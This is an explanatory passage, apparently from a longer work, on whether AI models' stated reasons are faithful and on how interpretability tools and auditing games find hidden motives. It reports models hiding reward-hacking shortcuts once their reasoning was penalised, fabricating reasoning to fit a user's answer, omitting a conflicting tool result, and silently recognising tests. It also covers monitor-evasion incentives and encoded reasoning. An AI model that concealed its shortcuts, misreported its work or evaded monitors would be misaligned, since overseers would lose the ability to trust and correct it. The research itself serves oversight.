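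Suppose a model writes, "The professor says C, but I'll work it out myself," and then argues for C. If it would have chosen B without the hint, its account is false, and Claude's stricter standard seems right. Mentioning the hint is still useful because it shows a reader which factor to test. Grok's remarks about applicants' backgrounds posed a similar difficulty in the search for unsuspected biases.

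A customer who sees only a model's final answer may miss influences mentioned in its reasoning. Using a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks the models suppress the information, but he had told them to select exactly one answer, so they may have been keeping their answers brief. Either way, a bank that sent customers only the final answer would be withholding the more informative text.

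### Why hint tests can exaggerate

According to Barez and colleagues, Zaman and Srivastava have cautioned that hint tests can overstate how unfaithful models are. Chance could be one reason. Young compared a single answer without the hint to a single answer with it, but a model can change its answer between identical runs even with the randomness switched off. A model that switched to the hinted option by chance could be counted as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint, even though the hint had not influenced it.

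The results also depend on the kind of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The model may mention harmful hints more often because they conflict with its own working, which gives it something to discuss. An average over hints chosen by researchers is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model fails to mention factors that influenced a real loan decision.

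Telling a model to report hints doesn't solve the problem. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In their ordinary reasoning, the models mentioned the hint 20.7% of the time, including cases where it had no effect. Telling them that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no clear difference. When instructed to look for hints and report them, the models did so every time, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that contained none. In a further comparison, the instruction lowered their accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made them follow the hints more often.

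Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, and 99.4% of the replies were yes. He concludes that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to mention them. The evidence for this is weak because the question was leading and the hint was still in the conversation, so a model could have found it by rereading only after being asked.

### Monitoring and explanation

METR argued in August 2025 that a chain of thought may be highly informative even if it is unfaithful in the strict sense. Whether that is good enough depends on what the chain of thought is used for.

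A company that monitors a model wants to know whether it ever does something dangerous. If a model takes an improper shortcut in 20 tasks, and each shortcut independently has a 25% chance of appearing in the model's reasoning, the chance that none appears is 0.75²⁰, or about 3 in 1,000. Someone who reads all the reasoning will almost certainly discover the problem. But an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her has only one case. If an improper factor decided her case, there is a 75% chance, at the same rate, that the reasoning omits that factor.

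Another advantage of monitoring is that a model may be unable to do something complicated without writing about it. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it produces the next word. Writing down an intermediate result lets it continue from there. To move money through six accounts without triggering a bank's alarms, a model would have to keep track of the amounts, the limits and the order of the transfers. If it can't do all that between one word and the next, some of the plan has to appear in the text.

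This argument doesn't cover simple influences, because a model can respond to a name or a postcode without any intermediate steps. The hiring models that favoured candidates by race or gender wrote justifications that mentioned neither. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about elaborate schemes than about the ordinary prejudice that can affect decisions on jobs and loans.

Even for hard tasks, the argument depends on the model having to do its long calculations in readable text. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in text that looks innocent to a human reader. Developers can also let models do more of their computation without writing it down, so that less of it has to appear in the text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent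 depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of written thoughts.

### Training a model to look well motivated

It may seem sensible to penalise a model for writing down bad intentions. But the penalty can remove the words and leave the behaviour.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a training run in which Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts also apply to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognises its tests instead of solving the problem. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became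 26% more frequent. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, every 1,000 shortcuts at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, while the number it did mention would have fallen from 888 to about 801. An engineer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have thought the model was improving.

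The run was small and not part of any product, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But Google also looked at a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, and that model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the first model to stop mentioning them.

Suppose honest work earns h points on average, a shortcut earns g, and writing about the shortcut incurs a penalty of p. Taking the shortcut openly then earns g − p, while taking it silently earns g. A large enough p makes honest work score higher than an open shortcut, but a silent shortcut scores highest whenever g is greater than h. Similarly, a manager who punishes recruiters for writing that they disliked someone's accent will get files that never mention accents, which makes the files much less useful as evidence of prejudice.

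Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, for this reason. But leaving the text alone does not guarantee that it will be candid. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers a model that earns rewards for completing a mission and loses points when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If the monitor catches a fraction q of violations, breaking the rule pays when

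g − qp > h,

where p is now the penalty for getting caught. With g = 10, h = 6 and p = 20, it pays whenever the monitor catches fewer than one violation in five. Baum argues that this kind of training can favour motivated reasoning even if nobody scores the reasoning itself. For instance, a model told to stay off a certain server might write that the rule was surely meant for beginners, and then use the server. If using it earns the reward, training will strengthen the text that led there as well as the action. The model's reasoning would then affect what it does and still be an excuse.

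Experiments on ordinary reinforcement learning, in which developers reward models for good results, have produced mixed results. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues used it to make models exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty cite a 2026 study by Han and colleagues in which training on correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points, but in their own tests, the sentences models wrote mattered most in those that had gone through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. These findings are compatible because a model may depend on every step it writes and still not write down where it got the answer it was working toward.

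Researchers can also study a model's motives by changing what it has reason to expect and observing what it does. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* investigates models that follow a task's literal instructions but not its purpose. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did this depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability, and partial credit. The researchers conclude that its behavior was more than a crude habit. This counterfactual test doesn't require the model to describe its motives honestly.

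### Asking a model about its aims

The loan officer could also question the model directly, but it might lie. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) looked for a way to make models confess. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. None of the conversations involved secrets or hidden aims.

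They then gave the model a long task with a secret aim in its instructions and told it to keep the aim confidential. In one task, it had to book flights for conference visitors only with American Airlines, even though those flights were far more expensive. Before the training, the model denied having a secret aim. Afterwards it almost always confessed, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of conversations with no secret aim. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, giving the model an innocent cover story didn't reduce the share recovered.

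The training made the model more honest about its secret aims but did not make it less likely to pursue them. The interrogation worked best when it began with a multiple-choice question, and questions about secret aims exposed more than questions about whether the model had done harm.

Practice in admitting small mistakes had an impressive effect. But the model's secret aims were written plainly in its instructions, so it only had to repeat them. If training had given the bank's model a preference against tenants, that preference would not be written there. To report it, the model would need some access to its own workings, or would have to infer it from its behaviour as an outsider would.

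Researchers call that access *introspection*. One test for it, according to *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026), is whether a model can predict its own answers better than another model can. Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that it could, which suggests that it has some information the other model lacks. But this is a fairly weak form of self-knowledge, because someone can predict that he will order fish without knowing why he prefers it.

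Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried a more direct test in 2025. He found a pattern of activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activations while asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. The concept appeared nowhere in the conversation, so the model couldn't have found it by rereading. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This shows that a model can sometimes report on its own internal state, but a report of an injected concept is easier to check than an explanation of a decision.

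### Training for accurate self-reports

Developers can also train models to describe themselves accurately. Hase and Potts mention a 2025 study in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report how they weighed different features when choosing between imaginary flats. The study resembles the research on stockbrokers and doctors, except that Plunkett and colleagues could use the correct weights to train the models.

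Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this kind of consistency should be a general goal of training. Developers could train a model to describe its behaviour accurately or to behave as it says it does. The second approach would make a model's stated reasons the kind of commitment that Peters thought only people could make.

Hase and Potts took the first approach, using pairs of questions. One version includes a cue, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor, and the other does not. The model answers both. A second model, the *simulator*, receives the question with the cue and the first model's reasoning and answer, then predicts what the first model answered without the cue. If the reasoning leads to the right prediction, Hase and Potts count it as faithful. Otherwise the first model tries to rewrite its reasoning to state plainly that the cue influenced it, until the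 simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

They could not simply count correct predictions, because many cues rarely change an answer. If a cue changes 16% of answers, a monitor that always reports "no influence" is right 84% of the time and catches nothing. Hase and Potts therefore used

√(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared),

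which gives that monitor a score of zero. Their training raised the score by about 35 percentage points. It did not aim to stop the model from deferring to professors, only to make it say when it had.

The gain was much smaller on ordinary questions, where training improved the simulator's accuracy by about 2 points. The simulator had to use the model's reasoning on one question to predict the model's answer to a second, which might ask about a different substance or replace "most" with "least". This test is harder because there is no planted phrase for the model to mention, and because Hase and Potts chose questions where the simulator would have expected a different answer.

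The improvement also did not carry over from cues that recommend an answer to cues that warn against one. A model with general insight into its own reasons should have been able to report both. The training may instead have taught the model to recognise a familiar kind of cue and mention it when it affects the answer. That would help a bank that already suspected postcodes were influencing its model's decisions and could train the model on examples involving them, but it would help less with a factor nobody has thought of.

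## Reading reasons from inside a neural network

An investigator with white-box access to the bank's language model could record every activation the model computed as it processed the woman's application, which would produce a huge list of unlabeled numbers. To learn why the model recommended a refusal, the investigator would have to work out what the numbers represent and which of them affected the recommendation. Researchers can often tell what a set of activations represents, but they need further experiments to show that those activations caused an answer.

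### Splitting activations into concepts

The simplest method would be to watch one unit of the network at a time and note what it responds to, but Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing* that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

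Suppose a model has only two units but must represent three facts about an applicant. It could use the activations (1, 0) for renting, (−0.5, 0.9) for debt and (−0.5, −0.9) for a low income. If only one of the three applies, someone who looked at both units could tell which. But someone who looked only at the first unit couldn't tell debt from a low income, because its activation is −0.5 for both. If all three applied, the activations would sum to (0, 0), the same as if none did, so the scheme works only if the facts rarely occur together.

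A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to recover such patterns. It approximates the activations at one point in the model, h, by a sum

ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ,

where each d is a fixed pattern, called a *feature*, and each a is how strongly that feature is present. There are usually many more features than units. In a common version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|).

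The first part is the error in the approximation. The second is a penalty for using features, so that only a few are active at a time. Rudin's search for short lists of rules made a similar trade-off by penalizing every extra rule.

Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. If those texts often mention tenants, landlords and monthly rent, the researchers might call the feature "renting". The label is a guess, since the feature might respond to any regular payment.

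Even with a correct label, an active feature shows only that the model represented something. The woman's form says she rents her home, so a renting feature would probably be active whatever the reason for the refusal. A loan officer who read the form would also know that she rents, but that wouldn't show he had held it against her.

### Tracing how a model adds

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how features influenced one another on the way to a particular output. To make one, Ameisen and colleagues first train a replacement for the parts of the network that process information at each word. The replacement uses features instead of the original units. They run it on a prompt, add corrections wherever its results differ from the original model's, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

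A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is how active s is and w is the strength of the connection from s to t. If a renting feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.3 to a feature that promotes the word "refuse", it contributes 0.6. The full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the least influential features. This typically cuts the number of points in the graph by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

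Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method to see how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and computed that the sum must end in 5. Combining the two results gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, but it doesn't match the graph. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of calculating. Nisbett and Wilson similarly thought that their shoppers gave the kind of reason people usually give. Claude's account was partly right,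 though, because it did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit.

The same calculation may have more than one correct description. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that they add by a method resembling the movement of clock hands. Ameisen and colleagues think many of Claude's features are essentially precise and approximate versions of this method, though some don't fit it.

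An attribution graph can also show that a chain of thought was made up to justify an answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, which it can't do without tools. The user claimed to have got 4. Claude wrote out reasoning in which the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated it. According to the graph, it had divided the user's 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would lead to that answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, 5 or division by 5, Claude moved away from 0.8. A hint test can show that a hint changed an answer, but here the graph also showed how. With an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph matched the written steps.

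The graph did not show why Claude used the user's answer at all. A language model also has *attention* layers, which move information from one word to another, and the original method copied their behaviour without explaining it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to cover attention.

These examples are among the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In 2025 it took a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words, and an application with payslips and a lending manual would be far longer. The graph also describes the replacement model, which may reach the same output differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis to test on the original model.

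### Changing activations to test a cause

To test whether a feature matters, researchers can change it while the model is running. In the simplest kind of *activation intervention*, they replace the activations h with

h + αv,

where v is the feature's pattern and α sets how much of it they add. A negative α weakens the feature. They then see whether the output changes.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", and the graph suggested that it had first identified the state as Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". As in a counterfactual test on an application form, they changed one thing and checked for an effect. But the word "Texas" wasn't in the prompt, so they couldn't have tested that step by deleting it.

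Another experiment used the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. This feature was also active when Claude predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so Claude could find the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that Claude was doing the sum and hadn't just memorised the date.

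A feature can be active all the time but matter much more to some answers than to others. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motive concerning *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents about an invented study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also began to act on some of the other five, which suggests that it had learned to please reward models in general and not just 47 separate habits.

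Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in this model that represented the invented biases. It was active for all 100 short prompts when they were formatted as a chat, but for only one of them without that format. Seeing it active in a particular chat therefore does almost nothing to explain why the model gave a particular answer. To find out why, the researchers suppressed the feature and several related ones.

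| What the model added to its answer | Normally | With the bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| A rhyme about the poem it had just written | 48% | 12% |
| Advice to call 911, after a question about law schools | 42% | 6% |
| A reminder to vote, after the same question | 56% | 0% |

The features had a large effect on these additions. The model also recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup, but the bias features had only a small role in the graph for that answer. Ordinary cooking features promoted chocolate more strongly, probably because training had made recommending it a habit. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so both the motive and the habit contributed.

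Interventions can mislead in some of the same ways as changes to an input. If two internal paths lead to the same answer, blocking one may not change the answer, as with the applicant who was both bankrupt and poor. Researchers also often push a feature far below its normal range, which can put a model into a state it never otherwise reaches. Journalists' tests of Rotterdam's model had a similar problem when they used it to score people who were unlikely to exist.

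### Turning activations into sentences

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs take skill to read. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that describes activations in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One, the verbaliser, receives the activations at a single word, h, and writes a short text about them, z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activations. Training minimises the average of

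‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. If the attempt is close to the original, the text must have contained much of the information in the activations.

The researchers measure success as

1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation).

Guessing the mean scores 0, and a perfect result scores 1. The systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the text was missing 20% to 40% of the variation.

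This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and some early versions did produce garbled text while their scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now first train both copies on summaries written by another model, so that the verbaliser starts with sensible English. To check for a code, they paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered texts, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

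They used the method to investigate a false report by Claude Opus 4.6. A user had given it a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and told it to use a calculation tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number. The texts suggested that Claude had already worked out 491 while reading the question and later relied on that result. The texts mentioned deception only when Claude gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that Claude had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive anyone.

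An attribution graph supported part of this account. Both the tool's result and Claude's own earlier result influenced the answer, but Claude's own had more effect. This explains why Claude answered 491, but not why it failed to tell the user that the results disagreed. The only evidence that it had no plan to deceive comes from the texts.

Researchers can also edit one of these texts to test whether something it describes influenced a decision. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text describing Claude's activations, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to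 Claude's own. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence about Claude's reason than the text alone, but the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers apparently couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

The texts often contain invented details. When Claude was completing a couplet about a rabbit, one text quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another named a specific historical source when the passage was about Korean historical records in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the texts for several nearby words. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training.

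Researchers can catch these mistakes by checking against the original passage, but they have nothing similar for statements about a model's reasoning. If a text about the bank's model included the statement that the woman rents her home and is therefore unreliable, the investigator could check the form to see whether the woman rents, but would need another method to find out whether the model had drawn that conclusion.

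### Whether a model knows it is being tested

A language model might recognise a safety test without saying so, much as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the new method found signs of this 16% of the time in a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files. Claude never mentioned a test. The signs also appeared on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, but in less than 1% of real claude.ai conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

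To get these figures, the researchers had the verbaliser describe the activations at 50 random positions in each response. They counted a response as showing awareness if at least one description referred to a test, which makes the rates sensitive to rare errors. If each description had a 0.5% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 22% of responses (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) would count as aware when none were. The low rate in real conversations suggests that such errors are much rarer there, but text that resembles an exam might cause more of them.

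Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure in two other ways. They strengthened or weakened Claude's representation of being tested, and the rate rose or fell accordingly. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests, and the rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several changes were small enough to be due to chance.

The checks support using the measure to compare tests, but a rate of 26% doesn't mean that Claude was 26% confident. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the method detected awareness less often than Claude openly expressed it, because the 50 positions usually didn't include the passage where it did so.

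The rates also don't show that Claude behaved differently because it recognised a test. A model might recognise a programming exercise from its format and solve it exactly as it would for a customer. To find out whether recognition mattered, researchers would have to suppress it and see whether the model's behaviour changed.

### Searching for planted motives

These methods are hard to judge on ordinary models because nobody knows the correct answer. In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour or motive in a model and see whether investigators can find it. Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model whose hidden objective was to please reward models. The teams did not know the objective, and three of them discovered it.

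Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had an AI investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, play the same game. To win, it had to discover that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that the model put chocolate in recipes. Earlier successes had relied heavily on searching the training data, so the researchers tested the investigator without that ability. According to Anthropic, it won between 12% and 15% of the time with the new method, and less than 3% of the time without the method, even when it had other tools for reading activations.

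This is a real improvement, but the investigator still failed in about six out of seven runs. If the runs were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, ten runs would include at least one success about 75% of the time. But on a real model, nobody could tell from the results which report was right. The choice of layer also mattered. When the researchers read activations two thirds of the way through the network instead of just before the middle, the texts mentioned some of the biases but not the reward models.

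*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) provides a broader test than one model with one hidden motive. It contains 56 models, each trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached. The researchers trained each behaviour into a model with either examples of it or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The set has one model for each combination (14 × 2 × 2).

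An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right, which is a generous standard.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus unformatted text for the model to continue, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
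| Chat, plus user messages generated by the model, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus opening words that the model has to continue, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries of automated safety tests | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus an intervention meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to activations. Without a helper model, they did no better than plain chat, partly because the investigator often failed to use them. The honesty intervention hurt the investigation because models confessed to things they had not done, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions.

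Methods that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder training against confession. For models with the stricter training, the investigator did slightly worse with these methods than with plain chat. When the stricter training followed training on examples, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Since nobody knows which of these models most resembles one that develops a hidden motive by itself, the 58.0% average is a poor guide to how often an audit of a real system would succeed.

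Sparse autoencoders helped in one of the cases. The investigator found a model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when it could see features related to regulation and criticism of government. These features prompted it to ask about particular laws. In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. The investigator saw features related to programming contests, but it asked general questions about code and missed the behaviour.

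Comparing a model with others can make a planted objective easier to see. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained one set of features on several models, then looked at what those features failed to capture in a new one. They had planted three objectives, including promoting an invented dessert brand, in each of two models. In all six cases, the planted objective ranked first among the leftover features, and intervening on that feature stopped the behaviour. Standard sparse autoencoders, which the researchers tried on one of the two models, missed the planted objective.

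### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their four-step system is called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits.

1. *Sample.* The system runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 answers to each.
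2. *Screen.* Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour.
3. *Investigate.* An AI investigator suggests causes and tests them by editing the prompt, usually 5 to 15 times. After each edit the system collects new answers, and a separate model uses the yes-or-no question to count how many show the behaviour.
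4. *Verify.* A judge reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the proposed explanation. The system discards investigations with low scores.

A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2, not counting the cost of running the model under study.

In one investigation, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a program that contained a function for choosing random numbers. The function took two inputs, "max" and "min", picked a random whole number from 0 to one less than "max", and then added "min". With a "max" of 10 and a "min" of 2, it would return a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers.

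When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and left the calculation alone, Gemma made the mistake in 3% of answers (1 of 30), down from 87%. That drop is far too large to be chance. The names "multiplier" and "offset" prevented the error, but "upper" and "lower" led to it, so not just any renaming would have helped. Gemma had evidently relied on what the names suggested instead of following the arithmetic.

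In another case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigator changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story stayed a comedy. The model had given no sign that the phrase was the cause, though a reader might have guessed it.

Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured results of the edits, because an investigator can overlook a cause and the written explanations may therefore be incomplete. They call an edit effective if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and ineffective if the change was no more than 15 points. The ineffective edits make good test questions because the investigator thought each one was promising enough to try.

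### Three tools that did not help

The researchers used these edits to test whether reading activations helps to identify causes. They gave a *predictor*, usually Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some predictors saw only the conversation. Others could also use one of three tools up to five times: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an *activation oracle*, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

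The table shows how well each predictor did on edits to Gemma's prompts. Each score is the chance that the predictor rated a randomly chosen effective edit above a randomly chosen ineffective one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
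| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The researchers also found no improvement on a second model, Qwen3-8B, or with more uses of each tool. They had Claude Fable 5 work overnight to find better instructions and settings, without success.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the thing that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among 479 effective edits, the natural language autoencoder's output described one as causing the other in only three cases, or 0.6%. The predictor had to infer the connection, and it could usually do that just as well by reading the conversation.

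Sometimes a true description led the predictor to a false conclusion. A user asked Gemma what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the goals of "xqc", a famous streamer. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and when the investigator changed that setting, Gemma stopped using the name. The natural language autoencoder's texts mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked someone well known and that changing the default would make no difference.

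The tools helped in other cases. Gemma had recommended a program called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor was unsure whether it would help to remind Gemma that a chatbot has to answer questions in ordinary language. The texts contained nothing about the difference between programs that can generate text and those that can't, so the predictor correctly decided that the reminder would be useless. On average, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

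Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommended their method mainly for suggesting explanations that researchers could then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that researchers need it even for this. They described four of the behaviours from that work to two older Claude models, which could not have read about the findings, and asked each for its five best guesses at the cause. Both models had the right cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For the calculation tool that returned 492, the right cause was always the first guess. This weakens the case for using the method to explain a puzzling answer that someone has already noticed, but it could still help researchers search thousands of conversations for answers worth investigating.

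### Why planted behaviour may be easier to find

A planted motive often leaves traces in a model's activations that are unrelated to the conversation. In some games, researchers train a model to keep a word secret. An investigator can find the word by looking for concepts that are active at the start of the model's reply but appear nowhere in the conversation. Similarly, in the model that pleased reward models, a feature about reward models was active when a user only wanted a recipe.

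With the random-number function, the cause was already in the prompt. The program contained the word "max", so an investigator who found the concept of a maximum in Gemma's activations would learn nothing. She would need to know how that concept affected the answer, which the tools seldom showed. Similarly, if the bank's model were biased against the woman's postcode, its activations would represent the postcode, but so would those of a model that read the postcode and ignored it.

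The two kinds of study differ in their tasks as well as in whether the behaviour is planted or natural. The task in an auditing game is to find what is hidden in a model as a whole. In CHIVE, it is to predict whether a particular edit would change a particular answer, and a predictor that sees only the conversation already does this well. A tool that helps in auditing games might therefore not improve these predictions.

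In CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues had to forbid predictors from changing the prompt, because a predictor that made the proposed edit would see the result. Predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the same experiment. The comparison therefore excludes the method that gave Lindsey and colleagues their best evidence of causes. It also omits attribution graphs, so it cannot show whether tracing the connections between features would have helped. Because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying them, nobody knows how high a perfect tool would have scored.

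Someone who can edit a prompt and rerun the model doesn't need a tool to predict the effect of the edit. Internal tools would be most valuable for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it silently recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as a bad sign for those questions, since a tool that can't identify causes when someone can check its answers deserves less trust when nobody can. But the tools may do better at detecting silent recognition of a test, which is closer to the kind of unexpected concept they have been good at finding.

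### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments to train models. They gave a model one of its own answers and a description of an edit to the prompt, then trained it to predict whether the edit would have changed its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 that came from that model's investigations of itself.

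Both models improved on new questions of the same kind and on questions from a different source, a set of simulated safety tests. They also improved on two hint tests that were not part of the training. In one, a user described a quarrel and said who they thought was in the wrong, and in the other, an exam question came with a cue such as a professor's answer. The table shows how often each model correctly said that the hint had changed its answer, followed by how often it said so when the hint had made little or no difference.

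| Model | User's opinion | Exam cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100%, 100% | 99%, 99% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82%, 9% | 83%, 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0%, 0% | 19%, 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11%, 0% | 45%, 1% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes to almost every question, so its answers were uninformative. Afterwards it usually identified when an opinion had influenced it, but it still reported an influence from exam cues on about half of the answers they had not affected. The larger model reported influences more often after training but still missed most of them. The training still carried over to unfamiliar situations better than Hase and Potts's had, probably because it covered a much wider range of causes.

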